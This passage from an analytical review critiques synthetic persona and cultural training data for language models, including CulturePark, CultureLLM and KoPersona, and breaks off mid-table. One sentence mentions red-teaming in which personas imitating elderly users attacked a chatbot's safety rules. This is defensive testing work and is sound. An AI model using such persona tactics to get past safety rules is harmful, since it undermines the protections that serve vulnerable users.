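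Few of these uses depend on an accurate picture of local life. A logic puzzle about a teacher planning a school trip works equally well in Lille and Lagos. Many of the uses Greco and colleagues list also draw on the American dataset, including the tool conversations and some of the chat and safety data. The research institute Ai2 also used American personas to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. Developers who choose the American set for general training may get more realistic content about the United States but no additional content about other countries.

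The best-known result from the collection comes from NTT DATA, a Japanese IT company that used the Japanese personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Greco and colleagues, citing a February 2026 post on NVIDIA's blog, report that fine-tuning the language model tsuzumi 2 on this data raised its question-answering accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%.

This is a very large gain, but the task was answering legal questions, and a model can learn which rule applies to a lease without learning how a tenant in Osaka would complain to a landlord. Greco and colleagues compare the model before and after fine-tuning but give no score for a model trained on the same number of examples written without personas. There were more than 300 generated examples for every original one, so practice on legal questions alone might explain most of the improvement.

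Another Japanese company, APTO, used the personas to imitate elderly users in attacks on a chatbot's safety rules, a task in which the speaker's identity matters more. After safety training, the share of successful attacks fell from 6% to 0% on 100 prompts. The result is useful for the chatbot but small, and we can't tell from it whether the imitation would convince an elderly Japanese reader.

In November 2026, NVIDIA announced a finance version of the Japanese data with nine million personas, according to FinWave Japan's *NVIDIA、日本語AI向け合成データセット2種を公開、金融領域のペルソナ900万件に* (2026).

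All the performance figures above come from NVIDIA's report. Some outside researchers have also tested the personas, but to answer other questions. Paglieri and colleagues compared them with human answers to a personality test to check variety of character. PICon, a test of whether personas contradict themselves over 50 turns of conversation, used seven of the national datasets. But a persona can be consistent and still be wrong about the place. A direct check would be to have local people read the life stories, as the TALES study did for stories set in India.

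### What happens as the model writes more of the persona

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, ran the experiment that bears most closely on NVIDIA's method. They started from Census Bureau data and let language models write more and more of each persona, in four steps:

- **Meta personas** have only facts such as age, sex, race and state, sampled from the census data without a language model.
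- **Objective personas** add measurable facts such as income, education and occupation. The model fills these in, choosing from fixed categories.
- **Subjective personas** add matters such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, which the model describes in its own words.
- **Descriptive personas** are free-form portraits that the model writes from the census facts.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 people per state and used six openly released models to produce about a million personas. They gave a model one persona and one multiple-choice question at a time, and asked it to choose the answer that person would give. The questions covered three US presidential elections, 500 items from Pew Research Center surveys and 20 everyday choices. For the elections and surveys, they could score the simulated answers against real ones. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions.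 For a yes/no question, the distance is the difference in the share of yes answers, so a simulated 70% against a real 50% would score 0.8.

The personas with the least model-generated content came closest to the 2024 election result. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the simulated electorate moved further left with each increase in generated content. When the model wrote free-form descriptions, every simulated state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

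Answers to the everyday questions shifted in a similar direction. Personas with more generated content were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, a liberal arts degree over a scientific one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no real answers to compare these with, so it is unclear whether the shift is an error.

A likely explanation is the tone of the personas, which became more positive and emotional as the models wrote more. Words like "proud", "family", "community" and "heritage" were common, while hardship and social conflict were largely missing. Rettberg and Wigers found much the same mood in their stories of revived traditions. Both studies suggest that models asked to describe a life tend to describe a pleasant one, in which culture is something to celebrate.

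The bias might instead come from the model answering the questions, if it treats any detailed persona as left-leaning. To test this, Li and colleagues had each model answer for personas that the others had written, and the pattern persisted. A quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely cause, but the models may all share the same habit, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, and a developer who switches generator could change a simulated country's politics while using the same census data.

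It is unclear how much of this applies to Nemotron-Personas. NVIDIA avoids some of the guessing by taking education and occupation from statistics, whereas Li's models filled them in. But its life stories are a lot like the descriptive personas, which did worst. Its instruction to avoid stereotypes may not help much, since Li and colleagues also asked for unbiased, realistic and diverse personas. However, their study did not test NVIDIA's data, covered only the United States, used models that are now old, and measured opinions, which are only part of culture. Models probably also add default details to Brazilian or Vietnamese lives, but this experiment can't show which details or how wrong they would be.

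Leaving the life story out wouldn't solve the problem. Short personas kept the simulated votes closer to the real ones because a vote needs no further detail. A story or a conversation does, so a generator that receives only an age, a job and a city has to make up the rest when it writes the training text, as happened with Persona Hub's removal driver.

### Other ways to fill in a life

Han and Heo (2025), in *Not All Personas Are Worth It*, tried to get local detail by editing existing personas. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check whether each of 200,000 personas from Persona Hub fitted South Korea. If one didn't, the model had to explain why and rewrite it. The model kept 85,878 personas unchanged and rewrote the other 114,122. The resulting dataset is called KoPersona.

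Many of the edits only swap names. A professor of digital anthropology moves from the UK to South Korea, and a filmmaker inspired by Danny Boyle is now inspired by Bong Joon-ho. A student in the Polish town of Tarnowskie Góry becomes a student in Seoul, losing the detail that she came from somewhere small. Another edit turns a Japanese blogger fond of the politician Taro Aso into a South Korean blogger who is critical of Japan's past actions but interested in reconciliation. The new persona is plausible, but it is also the first one many foreigners would think of.

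One edit seems plainly mistaken. The model replaced a retired coal miner with a retired factory worker on the grounds that the miner's economic background didn't fit South Korea. But the country had a large coal industry until the late 1980s, and whole towns in Gangwon Province were built around the mines. A retired miner with stories about a changing job market is very Korean, so the edit removed a piece of local history.

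None of Han and Heo's quality tests would detect this. As evidence of variety, they report that word overlap fell from 1 for Persona Hub to 0.38 for KoPersona. But an overlap of exactly 1 means identical words, and they describe Persona Hub as the reference, so the 0.38 probably measures how far the edited personas differ from the originals, not whether they differ more from one another.

A small classifier, trained to tell 10,000 original personas from 10,000 edited ones, was used to measure cultural fit. It classified 99% of KoPersona as having a South Korean context, but also 86% of Persona Hub, which suggests that the test was not very strict. A classifier like this can score well by detecting words such as "Seoul".

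Han and Heo also asked ChatGPT to rate how well 500 personas from each set fitted Korean culture, on a scale from 1 to 5. KoPersona averaged 4.55 and Persona Hub averaged 3.05. Since a model in the same family made the edits, the ratings mostly confirm that the personas match how those models portray Korea. They report no ratings by Korean readers.

Another weakness of KoPersona is that it inherits its mix of people from Persona Hub, so its proportions of farmers, soldiers and pensioners are not based on South Korea's. Nemotron-Personas avoids this problem.

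DeepPersona, another 2025 project, starts from a taxonomy of human attributes, a large organised list of things that can be true of a person. Such a list can lead a generator to cover parts of life it would normally skip, but it doesn't show what is true of people in a given place. DeepPersona claims that its personas deviate 17% less from human personality data. That would still leave 83% of the original deviation, and personality scores are weak evidence about local customs.

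Synthia comes closer to a real source of cultural content, because its personas are based on what real people posted on the social network Bluesky. A post about a cousin's wedding may contain details that a generator wouldn't produce on its own. But Bluesky users chose to join and chose what to post, so they are not a representative sample of any country. A developer could in principle combine the two approaches, using statistics to decide how many retired drivers from Recife to include and people's own descriptions of their lives to fill in the details. It would be hard, though, to find enough descriptions from people who rarely post.

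Researchers can judge any of these methods only against a stated population, but they often don't state one. Batzner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that many did not properly specify whom the personas were meant to represent. A persona described only as "a 45-year-old nurse" can't be checked against Manila or Glasgow because the description includes no location, but the generator will still have to place her somewhere when it writes about her day.

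## What do simulated conversations between cultures add?

Another way to get more out of a persona is to have it talk with someone who disagrees. CulturePark, the best-known system of this kind, produces fuller answers, and models trained on them improved on several tests. But CulturePark takes the cultural position in each conversation from a survey and removes statements that contradict that position. Later systems that supply the generator with local facts more plausibly add new cultural content, although the gains from training on their data are still small.

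### From one survey answer to ten training examples

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 write conversations between characters from different cultures. (This is a different Li from the one who tested census-based personas.) In nearly every conversation, Lily, a character from English-speaking culture, talks to a delegate from one of eight other cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish. Each of the eight has one male and one female delegate, such as Abdul and Fatima for Arabic. All the characters speak English because Li and colleagues found that models play roles best in English.

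A conversation starts from a seed, which is a question from the WVS or from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, together with the answer assigned to the delegate's culture. One seed asks about the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." The Arabic answer is "strongly agree". The seed then goes through five steps:

1. The prompt introduces Abdul and Lily, asks for their opinions and reasons, and gives Abdul's answer in advance. It instructs both characters to stay true to their cultures' attitudes.
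2. GPT-3.5 writes the exchange. Abdul calls it his duty and honour to meet his parents' expectations. Lily respects this but puts personal growth first, and Abdul responds by explaining filial piety. Follow-up prompts stop the talk from going in circles, for example by asking whether anything else in the delegate's culture relates to the subject.
3. GPT-4 extracts opinions from Abdul's side of the conversation, such as that he equates his parents' happiness with his own success.
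4. The program compares each opinion with the seed. It keeps opinions that support the survey answer and drops unrelated ones. It rewrites any that contradict the answer and checks them again, then drops those that still don't fit.
5. The program converts the remaining opinions into embeddings, sorts them into at most ten clusters and keeps one opinion at random from each.

Each remaining opinion becomes a training example. The question is what the model thinks of the statement about parents, and the answer is "Strongly agree" followed by the opinion. The 4,100 seeds became 41,000 examples, exactly ten per seed in every culture. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each culture.

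### Ten reasons for the same answer

Lily's words never reach the training data, because step 3 extracts opinions only from the delegate. She can affect the data only by getting Abdul to say more. Step 4 then drops anything unrelated to the opening question, which probably includes many of the digressions where unexpected cultural material might appear. The remaining opinions are reasons for an answer that the survey had already supplied.

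GPT-3.5 generates the reasons. Li and colleagues describe step 4 as factual verification, but it only checks that an opinion agrees with the survey answer. An invented reason for wanting to make one's parents proud would pass as easily as one that people commonly give.

Reasons can still be useful in training data. A student model trained only on the answer "strongly agree" learns one label. Adding reasons that mention duty, sacrifice and respect might help it apply the same attitude to a new question. Simulating a conversation is worthwhile if it produces better reasons than asking a model for them directly.

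Li and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the same kind of question and answer and asking for ten supporting reasons. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these lists and compared it with the CulturePark models on Chinese, Korean and Turkish content moderation (deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive or spam). The CulturePark models, which were trained on conversations, did better, even when GPT-4 had written the lists.

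This is the best evidence that conversation adds something, but some of the advantage over the lists could come from filtering and clustering. Those steps alone raised the Chinese score from 0.636 to 0.692, and Li and colleagues don't describe applying them to the lists.

For Arabic, conversations between a man and a woman from different cultures gave better training data than conversations between an Arab man and an Arab woman. A sample conversation between two Chinese characters suggests why. They mostly repeat each other's points, whereas disagreement leads the generator to elaborate. But the Arabic comparison covered only one culture and again used content moderation as the measure.

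The method has a more serious problem with variety within each culture. If the seed for each country is its most common answer, the delegate always gives that answer, and step 4 rewrites or drops any opinion that contradicts it. Two countries where 70% and 30% of people say yes would therefore come out at 100% and 0%, as in the caricature case described earlier, even if the delegates gave ten different reasons for each answer.

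The cultures are also very broad. Abdul and Fatima represent the whole Middle East, and the Portuguese delegates represent Brazil and parts of Latin America. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language is only part of culture and that cultural boundaries are fluid. They add that most test datasets are sorted by language, so they could not have evaluated a Moroccan model and a Jordanian one separately. That explains the broad groupings, but a student model trained on the data would still learn one set of Arab opinions.

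### What improved after training

In 2024, the fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on content moderation in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. Both models are now long out of date, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The results for each stage of the pipeline are more informative. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
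|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Opinions from the conversations | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After comparison with the seed | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After clustering as well | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Training helped a lot in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese but hardly at all in Portuguese. Clustering, the step meant to increase variety, raised the Arabic score by 0.028 and lowered the Portuguese one by 0.001. Models trained on conversations written by GPT-4 were only slightly better than those trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5.

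Content moderation is an odd way to test cultural understanding. The Chinese models improved most, but the Chinese test has only two datasets. One is about spam, and recognising spam has little to do with opinions about parents and working mothers. One of the five "Korean" datasets, CADD, contains English posts from Reddit. Li and colleagues also adjusted the number of passes through the training data for each culture, from two for Korean to twelve for Arabic, to improve performance. If they used the test scores to choose these numbers, the gains are somewhat inflated.

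The Hofstede questionnaire, which Luther and Brown also used, is a more direct test. Li and colleagues report that their models came much closer to the published national scores than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. This is encouraging, but a model trained on answers to value surveys ought to do well on another one. The scoring formulas contain constants that researchers can set to fit the published scores, so how close the models come depends partly on that choice. It is unclear how much a value questionnaire can establish about a model.

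In one test, Li and colleagues hired 24 participants, who each discussed one culture with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4. Afterwards, the participants tried to answer the Hofstede questionnaire as someone from that culture would. Those who had talked to a CulturePark model came closer to the published scores, with an average distance of 175.75, compared with 215.59 for the GPT-4 group. They also rated the experience higher, 4.33 out of 5 compared with 3.

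Only two people used each model for each culture, so one good guesser could change a result. The conversation outline also covered several of the questionnaire's subjects, such as disagreeing with one's boss and having two bosses. Participants complained that GPT-4 was vague, while the CulturePark models gave clear opinions. A model trained to open with "Strongly agree" would be clear and would help a learner guess a national average, but it could also leave the learner believing that everyone in the country thinks alike.

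### Simulated speakers drift towards agreement

Fixing the delegate's answer in advance is useful because, without this step, Abdul contradicted the Arabic survey answer on whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this problem is general. Models playing people from different countries give answers that are too similar, and their answers become more similar when they see one another's.

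They had 18 models answer 223 WVS questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. For any two countries, they calculated the distance between the two sets of answers:

D = √Σ(*x* − *y*)² / √ΣΔ²

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' answers to a question, Δ is the largest possible gap on that question, and both sums run over all questions. Xu and colleagues averaged this over every pair of countries and put it on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to 100, for opposite extremes on every question. The most common answers of real people in the five countries scored 44.07. The models scored between 20.44 and 36.12, so all of them understated the differences between countries. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the older GPT-5 mini scored 31.43.

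Even this variety was partly noise, because random sampling alone produced scores between 6.98 and 15.21. Using a different model for each country helped only a little. The best of almost 1.9 million combinations scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model.

Xu and colleagues then let the agents see one another's answers before giving their own. Each agent moved slightly closer to its own country's answers, but the agents also became more alike, and further rounds did not restore the lost differences. The experiment used survey answers instead of free conversation, so we can't infer from it exactly what would happen between Lily and Abdul. But it makes one of CulturePark's statistics less impressive. A model judged that 80.8% of the statements in a sample of CulturePark's conversations expressed cross-cultural understanding. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation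 brings out an ability to understand other cultures, but it may equally reflect the models' tendency to agree politely.

Giving the characters fuller backgrounds only partly solves the problem. *Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction* (2025) simulated conversations between personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. The personas reflected their backgrounds well, but they invented facts, drifted as the conversation went on and behaved inconsistently across languages.

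When designers of such conversations leave the speakers free, the cultures tend to converge, which is flattening. CulturePark keeps the cultures apart by fixing each culture's answer, but this removes the disagreement within them. Designers could instead set each speaker's answer individually, matching the proportions in the real survey responses, so that some Abdul-like characters disagree with the majority.

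### Scenes from daily life

People mostly pick up their culture from ordinary dealings with one another, such as asking a favour or correcting a junior colleague. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to imitate this with simulated conversations in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. The conversations take place within one culture, and the characters' behaviour is meant to show its values.

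GPT-4 adapted a set of social scenes to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the UK, so that a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the characters, each with a private goal. The prompts also described the country in a few phrases, such as "highly hierarchical" and "highly restrained" for China and "highly indulgent" for Mexico. The models played each of the 1,056 scenes twice, and a GPT model then filtered the conversations, leaving 509.

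Next, a model wrote the intention behind each line and any cultural expectation it identified. The students trained on both the conversations and these explanations. Liu and colleagues compare the conversations to learning by imitation and the explanations to learning by instruction.

The explanations can go wrong. In one example, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall gives a tourist directions to the toilet and then offers to escort him there. The generated explanation is that Chinese culture customarily shows respect and courtesy to an older person, but the guard is 35 and the tourist is 45. The offer is strange in any country, and a stock fact about China is used to justify it.

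The model also attached a cultural explanation to 53% of intentions in the Mexican conversations and 45% in the Chinese ones, but only 30% in the British ones. British people follow as many unspoken rules as anyone else, so a likely reason is that the model treats British behaviour as a default that needs no cultural explanation.

Liu and colleagues tested seven small models on 44 WVS questions about social values. For each country, a model answered as 1,000 people with the demographic details of real respondents. They measured the gap between the model's answers and the real ones with KL divergence:

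KL = Σ P · log(P/Q), summed over the possible answers to a question and averaged over questions.

P is the share of the model's answers that fall on an option, and Q is the share of real people's answers that do. A divergence of 0 means a perfect match. For example, if 70% of people say yes and the model always says yes, the divergence is about 0.36. Unlike a comparison of averages, this measure penalises a model that gives everyone the same answer.

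Training improved six of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.601 to 0.511 (lower is closer to the real answers), but was still a poor match. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488, but it was closer to the real answers before training than Llama was after it. A developer could therefore gain more by switching models than by adding these conversations.

The control experiments with Llama 3.1 8B come closest to isolating what conversation contributes.

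| Training data | Divergence from WVS answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Single maths problems | 0.590 |
| Conversations about maths | 0.582 |
| Conversations about facts from Wikipedia pages on each culture | 0.601 |
| Role-played conversations about foods, dances and festivals | 0.613 |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 |
| Explanations of intentions only | 0.604 |
| Social conversations with explanations | 0.511 |

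Training on social conversations alone produced about a third of the full gain, and training on conversations about maths produced most of that third too. The large improvement came only from training on the social conversations and the explanations together. Training on facts about food and festivals did not improve the survey score, which suggests that cultural knowledge and cultural values are fairly separate things for a model to learn.

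Part of the gain may be circular. The short country descriptions came from Hofstede's scores and from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their WVS answers. The generator was thus given a summary of the results that the students were later meant to match. The descriptions can't be the whole explanation, since the role-played conversations about food and festivals came from the same pipeline and didn't help. But Liu and colleagues don't report results for social conversations generated without the descriptions.

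Two reviewers from each country checked the explanations in five conversations. They found 87% of all intentions plausible but only 79% of the cultural ones, and for Germany the cultural figure was 61%. The reviewers sometimes disagreed completely, with one calling a conversation an excellent example and another calling it impossible for the culture. One reviewer said their judgement applied only to their own region. Liu and colleagues say that the conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures, and that a study this small can't settle the matter.

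### Adding local facts and local reviewers

Two datasets from Asia rely less on the generator's built-in knowledge. *SEADialogues* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, 2025) contains 32,000 conversations in eight Southeast Asian languages, including Javanese, Minangkabau and Tamil. The generator writes them directly in those languages, which avoids the stilted phrasing common in translations from English.

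People helped produce the conversations at several stages. GPT-4.1 mini first wrote 300 scenarios with blanks for culture-specific details, such as a family trip to a travel destination. The researchers filled the blanks from hand-compiled lists of local places, foods and names, so an Indonesian speaker might describe the rice paddies of Ubud. Rules kept the details consistent, for example by pairing Jakarta only with Indonesia. Human annotators revised weak or inappropriate scenarios, and the team discarded 90 of the 300 persona templates as too poor to use. Three native speakers per language then rated the finished conversations on criteria including fluency, naturalness and cultural relevance.

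Almost a third of the personas were discarded because they were not good enough, and a dataset without human checks would probably have kept many of them. Li and colleagues, by comparison, mention manually checking CulturePark's data only for safety.

But the lists can add only what fits in the blanks. The same scenario serves several countries, so a Thai family and an Indonesian one may take the same trip to different places. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* found the same pattern of local names in a common template. The names in SEADialogues are at least likely to be right. The reviewers could correct a scenario that was wrong for a country, but they would find it much harder to notice that GPT-4.1 mini had left out conversations people there have.

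*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator more detail. In its conversations, a person asks an AI assistant for help with a practical matter, such as a funeral, a family debt or a housing problem. The dataset covers ten regions of East and Southeast Asia and divides them into 58 groups, mostly by ethnicity and religion. With three age bands and two genders, this makes 348 personas. Malaysia alone has seven groups, which is a big step beyond a single persona like Abdul.

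For each conversation, the program combines a persona with one of 420 situations and looks up relevant material in 180,992 Wikipedia passages and a list of 962 taboos. In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father wants to hold a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. Hidden notes include warnings that burning incense indoors may break the hotel's safety rules and that families avoid major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. The father reveals his needs gradually and mentions incense only in his third message, when he complains that the assistant has overlooked fire safety.

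Tan and colleagues hide the notes from a model when they test it, so it has to work out the constraints from the conversation. When they generate training data, they show the assistant the notes so that its advice takes the taboos into account. They generated 274,295 guided conversations this way, half in English and half in local languages. In the notation used earlier, the persona or seed *k* now contains actual cultural material, although Wikipedia and a list of taboos record rules better than they record how people bend them.

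GPT-5 mini played the user, wrote the assistant's guided replies and graded the results. To check its grading, Tan and colleagues had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 of the conversations, with three ratings for each. GPT-5 mini was within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, since a judge that always gave a 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The check supports using GPT-5 mini to compare averages, but Tan and colleagues warn against treating it as an authority on cultural truth.

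They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the 27,860 conversations to which GPT-5 mini had given perfect marks for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Test | Llama 3.1 before | After | SEA-LION v4 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in English (out of 5) | 3.03 | 3.10 | 2.83 | 2.88 |
| Help in local languages (out of 5) | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| Multiple-choice questions on culture | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
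| Safety classification (F1) | 58.9% | 61.4% | 16.1% | 16.9% |

These gains are tiny for such an elaborate process. In the first two rows, GPT-5 mini graded models trained on its own writing, so the scores may partly reflect a similar style. The last two rows don't have this problem, but the main comparison includes no model trained on ordinary helpful conversations, and such training might have produced the same improvement. Tan and colleagues describe the results as a proof of feasibility.

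Selecting training examples by score could also undo some of the dataset's balance. Tan and colleagues gave all 58 groups equal weight so that minorities would appear as often as majorities. But GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower as an assistant to some underrepresented groups, including Tamil Hindu and Indian Muslim personas in Southeast Asia. If its guided replies have the same weakness, keeping only conversations with perfect scores would discard more from these groups than from others, and the student model would train on fewer of their conversations.

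## How are survey answers turned into training data?

The conversations in CulturePark start from a survey answer. CultureLLM, an earlier system from the same group, trains a model directly on the survey answers. These come from real people, so they can correct a generator's guesses, which an invented persona can't do. But CultureLLM keeps only one answer per culture for each question, which discards most of the variety the survey recorded. Two later methods, CultureSPA and CAReDiO, go beyond the small number of survey questions by having a language model supply the answers, but this gives up the survey's main advantage, which is that real people answered it.

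### From a table row to a training sample

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, picked 50 of the WVS's 294 questions by hand, on subjects from family duty to migration and elections. They used GPT-4 to multiply the questions, then fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-3.5, one per culture, for about $6 each. As in CulturePark, a culture here means the speakers of one language. For Arabic, the question about making one's parents proud goes through five steps:

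1. The researchers rewrite it as a multiple-choice question, with options from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree").
2. They average the survey answers, using Jordan and Iraq to represent all Arabic speakers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of Jordanians strongly agree, 30% agree, 8% disagree and 2% strongly disagree. The average is 1.52. If Iraq's average is 1.40, the two together give 1.46, and the nearest option is "strongly agree".
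3. GPT-4 rephrases the question with different sentence structures. A program compares embeddings and keeps five versions whose similarity to the original is above 0.8.
4. The program marks words that it could replace, and GPT-4 suggests synonyms. Two new versions of each rephrasing make ten new questions.
5. Each new question gets the same answer, "strongly agree", and a prompt telling the model that it is an Arabic chatbot.

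CultureLLM produces ten wordings of each of the 50 survey questions, which gives 500 new questions. Every culture has the same questions, and only the answers differ. CulturePark instead produces ten reasons for each survey answer.

Some of the reworded questions change the original meaning. One published example begins "The hope to bring vanity to my parents", and a model trained on it would learn that Arabic speakers strongly agree with that statement too. Such errors are probably uncommon, since 50 people with good English rated 100 pairs of original and reworded questions 4.60 out of 5 for similarity.

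The choice of questions is a bigger problem. About a third of the 50 questions are about how often something happens, such as robberies in the neighbourhood or bribery of voters, so the answers describe local conditions in the year of the interview. A model trained on them learns the crime rate in parts of Jordan and Iraq as if it were a feature of Arabic culture.

### What one answer leaves out

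In the invented figures above, 40% of Jordanians did not answer "strongly agree", and none of their answers appear in the training data. Real figures show how large this loss can be. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) gives WVS results for a question about how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. In China, 52% of people answered 1. In the United States, 39% answered 10, but a smaller cluster answered 1.

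A developer who trains on rounded averages would use 3 for China and 7 for the United States. The gap between the countries is about right, but 7 describes neither devout Americans nor secular ones. A developer who trains on the most common answers would use 1 for China and 10 for the United States, which caricatures the difference by widening the gap from 3.9 points to 9.

Both choices remove all variety within each country. The answers have standard deviations of roughly 2.5 in China, 3.3 in Slovakia and 3.4 in the United States. If the three countries count equally, the variance averages about 9.6 within countries and is about 3.1 between them. Keeping one answer per country therefore removes around three quarters of the total variance. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose this question because the countries differ so much on it, so the share lost is probably larger for most other questions.

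Fine-tuning can't restore what the data lacks. It adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ P(*a*) · log Q(*a*), summed over all answers *a*,

where P(*a*) is the share of training samples with answer *a*, and Q(*a*) is the probability the model gives that answer. The sum is smallest when Q equals P. If 39% of the American samples have the answer 10, the ideal student answers 10 in 39% of cases. If all of them do, the ideal student always answers 10. Rewording the question adds more samples with the same answer, so it pushes the student further towards certainty.

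As with CulturePark's delegates, a developer could avoid most of this by giving the samples different answers in the proportions the survey found.

### What CultureLLM achieved in 2024

Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 datasets in nine languages, nearly all of them content moderation tests like those used for CulturePark. The nine models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and roughly matched GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained only a little over 4%. All of these models are now several generations old.

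The rewording helped. Training on only the 50 original questions raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. Scores on most tasks rose as the researchers added up to 500 generated questions, but scores on every task fell with 1,000.

It is unclear how much of the gain was cultural. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often responded with long appeals for respect, while CultureLLM gave a clear opinion. Learning to pick an option would help with any yes/no test, whatever the culture. One check would be to train the Arabic model on the German answers and see whether it still improved, but the paper's main comparison varies only the rewording.

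### CultureSPA takes the answers from the model

Fifty questions cover only a small part of a culture, and many countries have no recent survey. Xu, Leng and colleagues argue in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) that a model already contains more information about other cultures than its default answers show. Their method, CultureSPA, uses questions from the WVS but does not train on the human answers.

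Llama 3 8B wrote 13,000 new questions modelled on 260 from the survey, and 12,847 passed a quality check. The model answered each question once with no country in the prompt and once as a person from each of 18 countries. If naming the country changed the answer, the question and the new answer became a training example for that country. This happened in about 27% of cases and produced 62,127 examples. The answer changed least often for the United States, as one would expect if the model's default answers are roughly American.

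The idea is that an unchanged answer is more likely to reflect the model's default than the country. A control experiment supports this. Training on the same number of unchanged answers improved the match with countries such as Canada and Britain but worsened it for Asian and African countries. A random sample of answers helped more widely, and the changed answers worked best.

However, this filter leaves out what countries have in common. If the model gives the same answer for Kenya as it does by default, that question never enters the Kenyan data, even when most Kenyans would agree with that answer. The student is therefore trained only on Kenyan answers that differ from a roughly American default, which could teach it to exaggerate the differences. Xu and colleagues have some evidence against this worry, because after training, the model reproduced more accurately which countries resemble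 one another in the WVS.

Training raised the average score only slightly, from 66.22 to 67.29 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model always gives the country's most common answer. The score fell slightly for four of the 18 countries, including China and Ethiopia. Asking the untrained model to consider similar and different cultures before answering raised the average to 67.50, a larger gain than from training. Using that prompt to generate the training answers as well raised the trained model's score to 68.01.

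Xu and colleagues also used just 13 survey questions, one per topic, instead of 260. The score was 67.28, almost the same as with the full set. They present this as an advantage because the method needs hardly any outside data. It also means that the survey supplied little more than a format and a list of topics. In the notation used earlier, the seed *k* is just a country's name, and everything else comes from the generator.

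### CAReDiO chooses data by two criteria

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, think that existing datasets contain too many samples that are either unimportant to a culture or equally true of its neighbours. They want samples that are representative, meaning that they reflect the culture's most central and widely shared features, and distinctive, meaning that they capture what sets it apart. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, they look for pairs with the highest value of

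p(*q*,*a*) in the target culture − γ · (average p(*q*,*a*) in the other cultures),

where γ sets how much the second part counts. Nobody knows these probabilities, so a language model estimates substitutes for them.

For representativeness, the model plays 21 raters: 15 ordinary people from the culture, three experts on it and three researchers who compare cultures. Each rater's score for an answer is

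Δ = log p(*c*|*q*,*a*) − log p(*c*|*q*),

which measures how much the answer raises the rater's belief that the speaker comes from culture *c*. The final score is the average over all raters.

This is an odd measure of what is widely shared. By Bayes' rule, Δ also equals log p(*a*|*q*,*c*) − log p(*a*|*q*), which compares how common the answer is in the culture with how common it is overall. An answer that 90% of people give both in Japan and everywhere else scores 0. An answer that 10% of Japanese people give, but only 2% of people overall, scores log 5, or about 1.6. The criterion therefore gives high scores to recognisably Japanese answers, including stereotypes.

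For distinctiveness, the model writes one answer for the target culture and one for each of the others. The program compares embeddings to estimate φ, the probability that a candidate answer does not come from any of the other cultures. The score is

Γ = φ · [log(φ/(1 − φ)) + log((1 − α)/2α)] + log(1 − φ),

where α is the weight given to the target culture. Once φ is above a threshold that depends on α, a higher φ gives a higher score.

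The generator then works in rounds, each time writing several answers to a question, keeping the one with the best combined score, and rewriting the question to favour similar answers. A third term in the score rewards samples that differ from the rest of the dataset. No surveyed person contributes at any stage, so the model's errors about a culture can pass both tests.

Yao and colleagues built a dataset for 15 cultures and trained models on 1,000 samples from each. They compared this with prompting the model to play someone from the culture, and with training on six other datasets, most of them also at 1,000 samples per culture. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The quiz tests cultural knowledge, and the open answers are responses to questions that people from many countries had asked chatbots.

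| Training data | Match with WVS | Hard culture quiz | Open answers (out of 5) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.68 | 38.90 | 2.10 | 53.18 |
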